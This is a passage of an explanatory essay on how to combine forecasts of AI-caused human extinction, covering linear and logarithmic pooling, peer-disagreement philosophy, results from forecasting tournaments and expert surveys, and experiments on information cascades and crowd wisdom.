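Robins's 42.22% corresponds to odds of 0.73 and log odds of −0.31, and the superforecasters' 0.88% to odds of 0.0089 and log odds of −4.72. With the same weights as before, the average is 0.4 × (−0.31) + 0.6 × (−4.72), or about −2.96, which converts to odds of roughly 1 to 19 and a probability of 4.9%. Robins called the 60% weight he gave the superforecasters largely arbitrary. He also acknowledged that he could have adjusted logarithmically, which would have made his headline estimate less than a third as high.

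The two rules differ most when one forecast is very low. If the superforecasters had said 0.001% instead of 0.88%, the linear result would have fallen only from 17.4% to 16.9%, while the logarithmic one would have dropped below 0.1%. Under the linear rule, the 40% weight on Robins's own forecast keeps the result at nearly 17% or higher, however low the superforecasters' forecast is. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) says that logarithmic pooling has the advantage of giving due weight to experts' low probabilities, and that it typically does better than linear pooling on real forecasts. Nobody can check whether it also does better on forecasts of human extinction.

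*Aggregating incoherent agents who disagree* (2017) reviews a more technical objection, that linear pooling gives different answers depending on whether people pool before or after learning something new. Suppose Robins and the superforecasters all learn of an event that is twice as likely if doom is coming as if it isn't. Robins gets 29.7% if he pools first and then doubles the odds, but 24.8% if everyone doubles their own odds before he pools. The logarithmic rule gives 9.4% either way.

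*Average probabilities, not log odds* argues instead for the linear average, using two experts who give an event probabilities of 10% and 1%. The linear average is 5.5%, while averaging the log odds gives 3.2%. The linear average is right for a listener who thinks that one expert has the correct probability but can't tell which, because that listener gives each figure a 50% chance of being correct. Some of Robins's reasoning has this form. He would defer almost completely if he knew that the superforecasters were well calibrated, and much less if he knew they were biased. If his 60% is the chance that they are right and he is wrong, the linear method gives 17.4%.

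*Every pooling rule has its world* (2026) shows that the logarithmic rule with equal weights, which averages the two people's log odds, is exact when both are reporting the same evidence. When they hold separate evidence, any average is too close to 50%. Two doctors who are each 90% sure of a diagnosis because of independent tests should together be more than 90% sure. Forecasting researchers therefore often move an averaged forecast further from 50%, and this "extremizing" has improved scores in tournaments. Extremizing would lower Robins's 4.9% further.

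Neither rule can correct for inputs that refer to different things. Robins used the superforecasters' 0.88% forecast for 2050, from the survey in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026). The survey asked about an AI catastrophe that kills more than 10% of the world's population within five years. His own number is for doom, which for him means at least human extinction, and he writes only that his figure for 2050 would be more than 42%. The survey question includes disasters from which humanity recovers, which are not doom, and excludes a permanent loss of control without mass death, which is doom on the broader definition.

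The mismatch hardly affects the linear result but changes the logarithmic one a lot. If the superforecasters put extinction alone at 0.1%, Robins would get 16.9% by the linear rule and 1.4% by the logarithmic one. If he used their 2.4% for 2100 instead, he would get 18.3% and 8.7%.

### The weight Hinton gave himself

The formulas can also be used to estimate how much weight a forecaster gave his own view. For Hinton, this calculation takes 50% as his own view and 15%, the middle of his range, as his adjusted estimate. He did not give the average estimate of the people he had in mind, so the 5% used here is only a guess. With these numbers, he gave his own view a weight of 10/45, or about 22%, if he was averaging probabilities, and about 41% if he was averaging log odds.

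The same three numbers are therefore consistent with Hinton counting himself as one voice among four or five, or giving his own view nearly as much weight as everyone else's combined. His range adds uncertainty, since results of 10% and 20% imply weights on his own view of 11% and 33% under the linear rule and 25% and 53% under the logarithmic one. Hinton probably didn't use a formula, but a critic who thinks he deferred too much or too little has to assume one.

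### What philosophers say about peers who disagree

Robins wished there were an established rule for how far to move towards the view of someone he only partly trusts, and concluded that it was mostly a matter of judgement. For about twenty years, philosophers have debated what people should do in a simpler case, when they disagree with an epistemic peer, someone as able and well informed as themselves.

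Adam Elga defended the equal weight view in *Reflection and Disagreement* (2007). Before thinking a question through, people can estimate how likely they would be to be right if a particular adviser disagreed with them. Elga holds that they should keep that estimate once the disagreement happens. For a peer, it is one half. David Christensen argued for a similar position the same year, using the example of friends who split a restaurant bill. One works out in her head that each person owes $43, and another, who is just as good at arithmetic, gets $45. Neither should remain confident. The first friend should not conclude from the answer of $45 that the second is worse at arithmetic, because that assumes $43 is correct.

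If Hinton had 20 peers who averaged 5%, linear pooling with equal weights would put him at about 7%, below the range he gave. He might reply that many of them got their views from one another, or that they were not all his peers. Elga leaves room for the second reply. People who disagree about abortion usually also disagree about many related moral questions, so each has reason, apart from abortion itself, to think the other a poor judge of the whole subject. Hinton and LeCun likewise disagree about both the risk of a takeover and how much today's AI systems understand. But if people can always use this excuse on large and messy subjects, the equal weight view will rarely change anyone's mind about AI.

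The view also doesn't settle which pooling rule to use. The friends in the restaurant divide their confidence between $43 and $45 rather than compromising on $44, which both think is wrong. In *What is the "Equal Weight View"?* (2009), David Jehle and Branden Fitelson tried several ways of turning the view into a formula for probabilities and found that the obvious ones conflict with standard principles of probabilistic reasoning.

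Thomas Kelly's total evidence view, set out in *Peer Disagreement and Higher-Order Evidence* (2010), is that what people should believe depends on both the original evidence and their peers' judgments of it, so peers need not always average their estimates. Suppose the evidence supports a probability of 20%, and one person says 20% while a peer says 80%. Under the equal weight view, both should move to 50%. Kelly objects that this treats the person who judged the evidence correctly the same as the one who misjudged it. The equal weight view would also count the two as reasonable if they had said 70% and 90% and then settled on 80%, although neither had any good reason to be above 20%.

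On Kelly's view, how far Hinton should have moved depends partly on how good his arguments for more than 50% really are, so counting experts can't settle it. This view is hard to apply, because a person who has misjudged the evidence feels just as sure as one who hasn't. Kelly accepts that other people's verdicts matter more as the number of independent peers grows, and with enough peers the two views recommend much the same thing.

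Kelly's approach also gives a reason to ask why people arrive at the same number. Robins told Shapira that he would trust superforecasters less if a third of them doubted that AGI was coming, a third expected it to be aligned by default and a third expected engineers to align it. One could also conclude the opposite, because doom requires many things to go wrong, and several separate reasons to doubt it might together justify a very low probability.

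### Whether modesty defeats itself

Some able philosophers, including Kelly, reject the equal weight view. Anyone who accepts the view should therefore give their opinion weight and become less confident in it. It then seems odd to keep adjusting beliefs by a principle one no longer firmly believes. The same problem affects modest epistemology in general, including the form on which Hinton should believe his lower figure.

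In *How to Disagree about How to Disagree* (2010), Elga replied that the principle should make an exception for itself. He compared the principle to a consumer magazine that rates other consumer magazines. The magazine can't consistently recommend a rival whose advice conflicts with its own, so giving itself the top rating is not arbitrary.

Christensen (2026) defends modesty but finds this exception hard to reconcile with the reasons for being modest. In *Thoroughly Modest Believing* (*Canadian Journal of Philosophy*), he points out that philosophers reach their views about rationality by the same kind of thinking they use for other disputed questions. Someone who stays certain of the equal weight view would have to explain how she found the truth when so many colleagues went wrong.

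Christensen applies modesty to itself and accepts the result. He imagines Modini, a beginner in philosophy who believes in modesty until she meets more experienced students. They insist that rational people trust their own minds and ignore evidence of their fallibility. Out of modesty, Modini concedes that they are probably right about what rationality is, but she keeps forming her beliefs modestly. She therefore forms beliefs in a way she considers irrational, which philosophers call epistemic akrasia.

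Many philosophers think akrasia is always a mistake. Others, including Christensen in earlier work, defended cases like Modini's by saying that she expects her modest beliefs to be more accurate, even if less rational. Christensen now thinks this defence is not general enough, because people can also disagree about what makes a probability accurate. Suppose a coin has a 60% chance of landing heads. If inaccuracy is the plain distance from the truth, someone who says 60% should expect to be off by 0.48, but someone who says 100% should expect to be off by only 0.40. Squaring the distances removes this odd result. But if the experienced students favour plain distance, a modest beginner may come to accept it, and can then no longer say that modest beliefs are more accurate.

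Christensen's new answer is that the beginner needs no such defence. People who learn that lack of oxygen has made their reasoning irrational should lose confidence, because such reasoning often leads to false conclusions. But learning that a belief fails to express unshakeable trust in one's own mind is irrelevant to whether the belief is true, just as a die's colour is irrelevant to whether it will land on two.

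This seems a better reply than Elga's, because it doesn't give the principle a special status that every other disputed view lacks. But it makes an adjusted figure harder to defend. Hinton could reasonably hold 15% while doubting the theory behind the adjustment, and those doubts alone would not oblige him to go back to 50%. He could not, however, confidently tell a critic that rationality required the adjustment. Christensen's principle also requires only that confidence "appropriately" reflect a person's fallibility, and he leaves open exactly how much movement is appropriate, so the principle would not settle whether Robins should use 60% or 80%.

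### Hearing only the result

Suppose a listener hears 17.4% and knows that the speaker gave some weight to a group whose estimate was 0.88%. If the speaker didn't adjust her own estimate, it was 17.4%. If she averaged probabilities, her own estimate was 42% if she gave it a weight of 40%, and 84% if she gave it only 20%. If she averaged log odds with a weight of 40% on her own estimate, it was 96%. The same figure can therefore come from someone who thinks AI will probably turn out fine or from someone almost sure of catastrophe.

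The figure may still be enough for a listener who trusts the speaker's judgement about other people as well as about AI. But if it later rises or falls, the listener can't tell whether the speaker has learned something about AI or changed her mind about whom to trust.

An undisclosed weight also lets a forecaster strategically soften an estimate. If Robins had put 80% of the weight on the superforecasters in 2026 instead of 60%, he would have announced 9% and could have defended it as proper humility. His 2025 result fell within the 1% to 5% range he had believed before he did the calculation. He told Shapira that he had already been thinking along the lines of his three factors, so they explained his intuition rather than excusing it. Readers can judge this because he published the factors. They can also replace his choices with their own, which they can't do with Hinton's calculation. For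 example, giving the superforecasters 20% of the weight and keeping Robins's two 2026 inputs produces an estimate of 34%.

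## Whose opinion to adjust to: forecasters, machine-learning researchers and safety specialists

Robins chose to defer to superforecasters, and giving their forecast a 60% weight brought his adjusted estimate to 17.42%. In February 2026, 59 leaders in AI safety and related fields gave a median estimate of 25% for human extinction or permanent disempowerment. If Robins had given their estimate the same weight instead, his adjusted estimate would have been 32%. Someone whose own reasoning gives 10% would lower that figure by deferring to the superforecasters but raise it by deferring to the safety leaders. Anyone adjusting an estimate this way therefore needs a reason to trust one group over another. Much of the evidence on which group to trust comes from a series of studies that began in 2022.

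### The tournament of 2022

The psychologist Philip Tetlock made superforecasters famous through his research on forecasting tournaments. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), a paper by Tetlock's colleagues on a later project, gives the usual criteria. Most superforecasters finished in the top 2% for accuracy in one year of a tournament run by a US intelligence research agency. The rest earned the title through very accurate forecasts on the public website Good Judgment Open. Both routes mainly tested people on geopolitical questions.

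In 2022 Tetlock's team brought 89 superforecasters together with 80 experts on AI, nuclear war, pandemics and other threats for the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. The recruitment notice, *Participate in the Hybrid Forecasting-Persuasion Tournament*, asked for at least three hours a week over 12 to 16 weeks and offered $2,000 to $10,000, depending on a participant's engagement and accuracy. Participants first forecast alone, then joined teams that discussed the questions and wrote up their reasons. The organisers gave prizes for good written explanations because they wanted to know whether people with opposing views could persuade each other.

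Forecasters can't be rewarded for correctly predicting human extinction, so the organisers used reciprocal scoring for questions about the years after 2030. Participants gave their own forecasts and also predicted what the other experts and superforecasters would say, and they earned more if those predictions were accurate. The method assumes that people who can anticipate a careful group's answers are probably good forecasters in general. Nobody has yet been able to check this assumption over long periods.

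Rose Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the organisers, reports that the median estimate of the chance that AI reduces humanity to fewer than 5,000 people by 2100 was 0.38% among superforecasters and 3% among AI experts. For a catastrophe in which AI kills more than a tenth of humanity within a five-year period, the medians were 2.13% and 12%. But individuals differed widely. Excluding seven people who answered exactly zero, the middle 90% of participants put the probability of extinction from AI between about one in a million and 37%.

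Participants who did well at reciprocal scoring tended to give lower estimates of risk. The top fifth of the AI experts, only five people, put the probability of extinction by 2100 at 0.24%. The superforecasters scored better than the experts overall because they were better at predicting other superforecasters; the two groups were about equally good at predicting the experts. Hadshar notes that superforecasters are a fairly small social group who have spent a lot of time discussing forecasts with one another. Their higher scores may therefore reflect familiarity with each other's views rather than better judgment about the future.

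Few participants changed their minds during four months of discussion. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, say this would be puzzling if participants had weighed the evidence as ideal reasoners would. They think it more likely that participants looked for evidence that confirmed their views, especially on distant questions, where nobody would soon prove them wrong. Consistent with this, the participants most worried about AI made extreme forecasts only for the long run. These participants also overestimated how worried everyone else was. Someone who overestimates others' worry will adjust her own estimate too little, even if she gives their opinions exactly the weight she intends to.

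Tetlock's team, by then a nonprofit called the Forecasting Research Institute, presented the results in *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*. In the comments, participants offered more ordinary explanations. One recalled waiting more than a week for replies, by which time he had forgotten the details of his own forecasts. He knew most of his teammates only by anonymous usernames. Another thought comment threads were a poor way to settle such complicated disagreements and had wanted to set up calls. The dropout rate was 51% among experts and 19% among superforecasters.

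### A second attempt at persuasion

The institute tried again in April and May 2023, with only one topic. According to *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, the institute recruited 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, and 11 people concerned about AI. Over eight weeks, they read, argued online and talked on video calls. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

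The sceptics' median probability of an existential catastrophe caused by AI by 2100 rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, while the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. If the groups had given each other equal weight by averaging their initial probabilities, both would have ended at about 12.5%. Many participants said that any changes in their forecasts did not come from the arguments they had heard.

Whether the concerned group appears to have done nearly all the compromising depends on the pooling rule. Suppose all the movement was deference. If people average probabilities, the concerned group gave the sceptics a weight of 20%, while the sceptics gave the concerned group less than 0.1%. If they average log odds, the weights are about 5% and 3%, so the two groups were almost equally stubborn.

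Misunderstanding doesn't explain much of the gap, since each group could summarise the other's arguments well. Both groups also expected powerful AI. The median sceptic gave a 90% chance that by 2100 AI would outperform people at more than 95% of economically relevant cognitive work, and the median concerned participant gave 88%. They disagreed about what would happen next. The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, and many doubted that even a very capable AI could kill everyone. The concerned group thought of how the arrival of humans had wiped out large mammals on most continents. The concerned group expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future in 2045, while the sceptics expected this in 2450.

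When the institute asked about the next thousand years and counted large falls in population or well-being as well as extinction, the sceptics' median was 30% and the concerned group's was 40%. So someone who defers to these sceptics should think AI is very unlikely to destroy humanity this century, but can't quote their 0.12% as evidence that they believe AI is safe, because that figure leaves out most of what they fear.

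The participants also looked for questions that would be answered by 2030 and might bring the two sides closer together. One of the best was whether METR or a similar group would find that AI had developed dangerous abilities, such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. They expected the answer to close only about 1.2 points of the 22.7-point gap. Events over the next few years therefore probably won't show whom to trust about 2100.

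### How the short-term forecasts turned out

By 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports that both groups had underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters by more. AI systems performed at gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. The superforecasters had given this a 2.3% chance, and the experts 8.6%. AI also did much better than expected on three standard tests of mathematics, general knowledge and reading. Across these four questions, the superforecasters had given an average probability of 9.7% to what actually happened, and the experts 24.6%.

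Multiplying the probabilities for the four results gives the experts an advantage of about 65 to 1. This overstates the evidence against the superforecasters, because the results aren't independent. Anyone who expected AI to improve slowly in 2022 would have got all four wrong for the same reason.

The experts did worse on some other subjects. They predicted that machines would remove 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, and the superforecasters predicted 0.32 million. The true figure was 0.01 million. Over all 38 questions, the superforecasters were about as accurate as experts answering questions in their own fields. Individuals in both groups did no better than a simple rule of predicting no change, partly because many questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen.

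The institute found almost no correlation between participants' accuracy on the short-term questions and their estimates of long-term risk from AI and other dangers. The results therefore give no good reason to prefer low estimates because accurate people make them, or high ones because people who expected faster AI progress make them.

Robins thought that superforecasters who had so badly misjudged AI's abilities might have misjudged its dangers by a similar margin. But in a follow-up survey after the tournament, Hadshar and the institute asked participants to assume that AGI would exist by 2070. Among the superforecasters who responded, the median chance of extinction by 2100 rose from 0.225% to 1%. For the experts it rose from 2% to 6%. Even when they assumed AGI, the superforecasters' median was half of what the experts' had been without that assumption. If the superforecasters' low estimates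 are wrong, the main error is probably in what they think advanced AI would do, and the result of a maths competition provides little evidence about that.

### The same question four years later

The Forecasting Research Institute now surveys a standing panel of superforecasters, members of the public and AI experts. The panel had 339 experts when it started in 2025, drawn from computer science, the AI industry, economics and policy research. In May and June 2026, in the survey from which Robins took his 0.88%, the institute asked almost the same question as in 2022 about AI killing more than a tenth of humanity. The table compares the medians. The experts' figures for 2030 and 2050 come from the institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026).

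| | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, 2022 | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| Superforecasters, 2026 | 0.1% | 0.88% | 2.4% |
| Experts, 2022 | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| Experts, 2026 | 0.3% | 2% | 2% if AI progress is slow, 10% if it is rapid |

Between the two surveys, superforecasters greatly raised their expectations of what AI can do. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, in spring 2026 they expected that by 2028 AI would complete software tasks that take a human expert eight hours, with an 80% success rate. The experts expected this two years later. The superforecasters' risk estimate for 2030 also rose tenfold, though only to one in a thousand, while their estimates for 2050 and 2100 hardly moved. This supports the view that their low long-term estimates never depended much on AI being slow to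 arrive. A critic could reply that after being so wrong about AI's progress, they should have changed their long-term estimates more.

The experts' figure for 2050 fell from 5% to 2%, but some of the fall probably reflects a change in who answered rather than anything learned about AI. The 2022 figure came from 30 people in a tournament that recruited heavily from the effective altruism movement. Of the tournament's experts, 42% had attended one of the movement's meetups, compared with 9% of its superforecasters. The newer panel is larger and broader. A researcher who deferred to "the experts" in both years would have carried the effect of that change into her own estimate.

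Superforecasters consider some dangers from AI likely. In the 2026 survey, their median probability was 70% for an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or causes $100 billion in damage by 2050. The experts gave 62% and the public 35%. A researcher at 65% for that smaller event would raise her estimate by deferring to superforecasters and lower it by deferring to experts.

### Researchers and safety leaders

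Many people who cite "AI researchers" mean a survey that Katja Grace and colleagues ran in late 2023 and reported in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024). The 2,778 respondents, who had all published in leading AI journals and conferences, gave a median probability of 5% and a mean of 14.4% that AI would cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment within 100 years. The mean is much higher because a minority gave very large numbers, so anyone who defers to these researchers has to decide which average to use.

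Machine-learning researchers are by far the largest sample, but their answers seem to depend a lot on the wording. Asked about the chance that AI would ever cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment, respondents gave a median of 5%. Other respondents, asked only about such outcomes caused by a failure to control AI, gave a median of 10%, although the narrower event can't be more likely. Respondents also gave a 50% chance that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047, but a 50% chance that every occupation would be fully automatable only by 2116. Most of them work on making AI systems perform better, which doesn't require them to have thought through what happens if the systems escape control.

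Other groups have similar trouble with small probabilities. The tournament's organisers surveyed the general public about extinction, and the median estimate fell from 5% to about one in 15 million when respondents were asked for odds instead of a percentage. A member of the institute's staff thought specialists and superforecasters would be less affected, but agreed that the effect was surprisingly large.

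The safety leaders mentioned at the start of this section have certainly thought about the question. They were going to the 2026 Summit on Existential Security, an invitation-only meeting for people working on the largest risks to humanity. The organisers asked them for the probability of "human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100". The 59 who agreed to publication gave answers from 5% to 95%, with a median of 25% and a mean of 34%. The survey question didn't mention AI, so these figures also cover nuclear war and engineered diseases. Several respondents stressed that disempowerment need not mean extinction, and one put extinction alone below 10%.

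One critic argued that the event's organisers had invited people partly because they already shared a set of ideas, told them to read memos by some of that group's most central members, polled them, and then presented the results as what leaders in the field believe. He guessed that the invitees represented about 30% of the thinking on the subject. An organiser agreed that the event selected for particular views, but replied that attendees' votes soon determined which memos were most prominent, and that many people had probably answered the poll before reading any.

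The memos he complained about argued for work on the danger of a few people using AI to seize power. They could easily have affected answers to the survey's questions about where to spend money, but are less likely to have moved many people's risk estimates to 25%. The selection of guests matters more for that figure, because people who think the risk is 1% seldom build a career on preventing it, and the few who do are unlikely to be invited to a summit about it.

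The main candidates for deference therefore differ in what they estimated as well as in what they think:

| Who answered | Event | Period | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| 88 superforecasters, 2022 | AI leaves fewer than 5,000 people alive | By 2100 | 0.38% |
| 29 AI experts, 2022 | Same | By 2100 | 3% |
| 11 sceptics, 2023 | Existential catastrophe caused by AI | By 2100 | 0.12% |
| 11 concerned participants, 2023 | Same | By 2100 | 20% |
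| Part of a sample of 2,778 AI authors, 2023 | AI causes extinction or similar disempowerment | Within 100 years | 5% |
| Superforecasters on the institute's panel, 2026 | AI kills more than 10% of humanity within five years | By 2100 | 2.4% |
| 59 safety leaders, 2026 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment from any cause | Before 2100 | 25% |

### Defending the choice of group

A good record is the most obvious reason to trust someone's forecasts, and superforecasters have the best-documented one. But they earned it almost entirely on questions that resolve within a couple of years, and success on such questions is little evidence of skill at estimating very small probabilities. Suppose one forecaster gives each of many unrelated disasters a 0.38% chance and another gives each of them 3%. Each disaster that doesn't happen favours the first forecaster by a factor of only 1.03. It would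 take 26 of these results to double the odds that the first forecaster is more accurate, while a single disaster would shift the odds towards the second by a factor of about eight.

Forecasters with good track records also disagree with each other about AI risk. A commenter on the tournament announcement pointed out that some of the strongest performers in forecasting contests run by the blogger Scott Alexander give higher estimates than the typical superforecaster. They include Samotsvety, a small team of forecasters, and Metaculus, a website that combines many people's predictions. Samotsvety's members once put the chance of a takeover by misaligned AI by 2100 at 25%, provided that no other catastrophe came first. Someone who defers to people with good track records can therefore justify an estimate as high as the safety leaders'.

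Subject knowledge is a reason to listen to AI researchers and safety specialists, but an AI catastrophe involves several subjects. Someone who knows how developers train a model may know little about whether governments would shut it down, or how hard it is to kill people in remote places. One solution is to defer on each part of the problem separately. In her spreadsheet, Ruth might raise the chance of dangerous AI systems from 80% to 90%, because both sides of the institute's 2023 study expect very capable AI this century. She might keep the chance of unintended goals at 75%, because most of the safety specialists she trusts would put it there. She might then lower the chance that people fail to stop the systems from 50% to 30%, because forecasters who study wars and disasters expect more effective resistance than she does. The product of the three would fall from 30% to about 20%. She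 would still have to choose advisers for every step, but readers could see what she had accepted from whom.

Selection effects weaken the safety specialists' opinion more than the other groups', but don't make it worthless. If the arguments for AI risk are good, people who study them closely should become worried, and if the arguments are bad, only people who are easily worried will keep studying them. A survey of specialists gives a high number in both cases. Better evidence would come from people who study the arguments for some other reason. The closest example is the sceptics in the 2023 study, whom the institute paid to study the arguments. After about 80 hours, they had barely changed their views. But the institute had recruited them because they were sceptical, and they may have needed longer to appreciate arguments that others have worked on for years.

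The institute's expert panel may be the best starting point for someone who wants to defer to a single group. Its members know more about AI than most superforecasters do, and they weren't chosen for their fear of extinction, as the summit's participants in effect were. Their forecasts for 2100 are also conditional on how fast AI improves, so a researcher can use the figure that matches her expectations about progress. She would still need a separate estimate for a permanent loss of control without mass death, because the panel's question doesn't cover that outcome.

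Researchers' reasons for choosing a group will be more convincing if they chose it before seeing its estimate. They can also show how much the choice changes their own estimate. Ruth reached 15% by giving her colleagues five sevenths of the weight. She would have reached 12% if she had given that weight to the 2022 superforecasters' extinction estimate, or 29% with the safety leaders' median.

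## What groups lose when members report adjusted numbers

Ruth gave five sevenths of the weight to her colleagues' 5% because she assumed that each of them had reached a low figure by their own reasoning. But her colleagues may have been deferring too. Suppose one colleague whom the others admire puts the risk at 1%, and the others started at 20% and moved most of the way towards 1%. Ruth would think she was deferring to the whole group when she was deferring mainly to one person. The other colleagues' own reasoning, which was closer to hers, would have had almost no influence on her.

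### Lewis's case for publishing the impression

In his 2017 defence of modesty, Gregory Lewis expects a sensible researcher to believe her adjusted figure, but he thinks that figure is mostly for private use. He thinks her impression is usually more helpful to publish, because other people need it to make their own adjustments.

In his example, Adam thinks it 80% likely that a certain tree is an oak, and Beatrice thinks it 40% likely. Beatrice defers and announces the midpoint, 60%, while Adam stays at 80%. Charlie also starts at 40%, averages that with the two figures he has heard, and gets 60%. The average of the three original impressions is only 53%. Charlie has counted Adam's opinion one and a half times, because it makes up half of Beatrice's 60%. He can't correct for this double counting unless he knows that Beatrice adjusted.

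The same thing can happen with forecasts of an AI catastrophe. Suppose Ana's impression is 50%, while Ben's and Carla's are both 10%. A listener wants to average the three impressions but hears only what each person reports. In the table, anyone who adjusts moves halfway towards the average impression of the other two, except in the last row, where all three adopt the group's average.

| Who adjusts | Ana | Ben | Carla | Listener's average |
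|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 50% | 10% | 10% | 23.3% |
| Only Ana | 30% | 10% | 10% | 16.7% |
| Only Ben and Carla | 50% | 20% | 20% | 30% |
| Everyone, halfway | 30% | 20% | 20% | 23.3% |
| Everyone, fully | 23.3% | 23.3% | 23.3% | 23.3% |

If only Ana adjusts, her impression makes up one sixth of the listener's average instead of one third, and the average falls from 23.3% to 16.7%. If only Ben and Carla adjust, it rises to 30%. The listener's average is therefore wrong whenever some people adjust more than others, and it moves towards the views of those who adjust least. Averaging log odds would change these figures, but the result would still be skewed. If some of the 59 safety leaders surveyed in 2026 gave adjusted estimates and others gave impressions, the average of their answers is skewed in the same way.

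When everyone adjusts equally, the average stays the same but the disagreement shrinks or disappears. A minister who hears 50%, 10% and 10% has a reason to ask Ana what she has noticed that the others haven't. But if all three say 23%, the minister will probably think that three experts studied the question separately and reached the same answer.

Lewis also worries that if everybody only deferred, nobody would need to study the subject, and so nobody would discover anything. He therefore wants people to develop and defend their own views even when they think those views are probably wrong. One commenter under *Independent impressions* goes further and argues that people who are useful to a community mainly for their opinions should make a habit of partly ignoring what others believe. This would make their opinions more useful to everyone else, even though their beliefs would be a worse guide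 for their own decisions.

One reader of Lewis's essay objected to publishing only the impression, arguing that people who announce one number and act on another will seem either insincere or unable to act on their own beliefs. The reader concluded that people should always report both the impression and the adjusted figure. Claire Zabel also preferred reporting both, and ranked the impression alone second and the adjusted figure alone last. She feared that calls for modesty would lead people to publish only the adjusted figure. Lewis agreed that this was a risk, but thought that double counting did limited harm at the time because most people outside the effective altruism and rationalist communities were not very modest.

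### Information cascades

Two papers published in 1992 showed that a group of sensible people can go badly wrong by learning from one another. In *A Simple Model of Herd Behavior*, the economist Abhijit Banerjee imagined 100 people choosing between two neighbouring restaurants, A and B. Everyone starts out thinking A is very slightly more likely to be better. Each person also has a private tip, and all the tips are equally reliable. Ninety-nine tips favour B, but the person whose tip favours A chooses first.

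That person goes to A. The second has a tip for B, but can infer that the first had a tip for A. The two tips cancel out, so the second person follows the slight initial preference for A and goes there too. The second person would have chosen A with either tip, so the third learns nothing from that choice, faces the same decision, and also chooses A. All 100 people end up in A, although their combined tips show that B is almost certainly better.

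Sushil Bikhchandani, David Hirshleifer and Ivo Welch called this an informational cascade and worked out how often it leads to the wrong answer. Suppose each person's private evidence is right two times out of three, and people who find the evidence evenly balanced toss a coin. A long line of people will then settle on the wrong answer 29% of the time, hardly better than the 33% for one person deciding alone. If 100 people instead voted without hearing one another, the majority would be wrong less than once in a thousand times. Because a cascade rests on the evidence of the first few people, a small piece of public news can reverse it.

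These models assume that people see what others choose, but not how strong their evidence is. That assumption fits a community whose members say only "I'm worried" or "I'm not worried", but not one whose members publish their impressions as probabilities, because each new number adds the speaker's own evidence. An adjusted probability still contains some of that evidence but, as with Robins's 17.42%, the listener can extract it only if the speaker explains the adjustment.

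Deference can slow a group's learning even without a full cascade. A commenter on Lewis's essay simulated people guessing a cow's weight one after another, with each guess a weighted average of the crowd's average so far and the guesser's own observation. The more people relied on the crowd's average, the more slowly it approached the true weight. But any one person would guess best by copying that average and benefiting from the information the others supplied. This held unless the others were already giving the crowd's average more than about 78% of the weight in their guesses. The 78% figure depends on the details of the simulation, but experiments with real people have found a similar conflict between individual and group accuracy.

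### Experiments on crowds

For *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect* (2011), Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues asked 144 students in Zurich six factual questions, such as how many murders Switzerland had registered in 2006. The students were in groups of 12, each in a separate cubicle, and answered each question five times. They earned money for every answer close to the truth. Between rounds they saw the average of their group's answers, all 12 individual answers, or nothing, depending on the question.

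Students who saw other people's answers gave more similar answers themselves, but the group's average did not become significantly more accurate. Their guesses also shifted so that the true answer was closer to the edge of the group's range, and someone relying on the middle of that range would have been more likely to miss it. These students became more confident than those who had not seen other people's answers. If AI researchers behave in the same way, they may come to agree more and feel more confident without their collective estimate becoming more accurate.

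The title overstates the damage, however. Lorenz and colleagues report in a footnote that the groups' error actually fell slightly. The individual students also improved, which follows from an identity that holds for any set of guesses:

squared error of the average = average squared error of the individuals − variance of the guesses.

If guesses become less varied but the error of their average stays the same, the individuals' errors must have shrunk. Simon Farrell confirmed this when he reanalysed the data later that year. Looking at the other answers therefore helped individual students guess more accurately, even though the group gained little.

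The conflict was sharper on Estimize, a website where professionals and amateurs forecast company earnings. Users could normally see one another's forecasts before making their own. For *Harnessing the Wisdom of Crowds* (2019), Da and Huang persuaded the site in 2015 to hide these forecasts from randomly chosen users. They matched each "blind" forecast with one made within a day by another user who could see the others' forecasts. They could then compare the average blind forecast with the average matched forecast for each of 103 earnings announcements.

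Users who could see the other forecasts were individually more accurate than blind users, who could not, by about a fifth of a cent per share. But the average of the blind forecasts came closer to the true earnings in 62 of the 103 cases. A fair coin would give at least 62 heads in 103 tosses between 2% and 3% of the time, so this evidence is only suggestive. A pilot covering 13 companies let blind users revise their forecasts immediately after seeing everyone else's. The average of their original forecasts was significantly better than the average of their revised ones in ten cases, worse in two, and tied in one.

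The results convinced Estimize to hide other users' forecasts from everybody, starting in November 2015. Before the experiments, the average of its users' forecasts had beaten the Wall Street analysts' average 57% of the time. In the year after the switch, it did so 64% of the time for the same companies. Other things may have changed on the site, but Da and Huang found that the improvement did not come from larger numbers of forecasts. They also found that users tended to give their own information too much weight, which made their individual forecasts less accurate, and they suggest that this overconfidence helped the group. A forecaster who defers too little to others can therefore be less accurate than a modest one and still contribute more to the average.

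Joshua Becker, Devon Brackbill and Damon Centola reached a more favourable conclusion about social influence in *Network dynamics of social influence in the wisdom of crowds* (2017). They recruited 1,360 people online to guess quantities such as the number of sweets in a jar or the calories in a meal. Most participants belonged to networks of 40. After guessing alone, they saw the average guess of the people they were connected to and could then revise their own guess twice. In some networks everyone had the same number of connections, while in others one person had far more than the rest.

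In the equal networks, the spread of the guesses fell by 43%, individual errors by 23%, and the error of the group's average by 10%. People whose first guesses were further from the truth tended to revise them more, so the more accurate members had more influence on the final average. The unequal networks improved only when the central person's guess pulled the group towards the truth. In a later experiment on financial forecasts, Becker again found that individuals became more accurate, but did not find the same improvement in the group's average.

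### Why the experiments disagree

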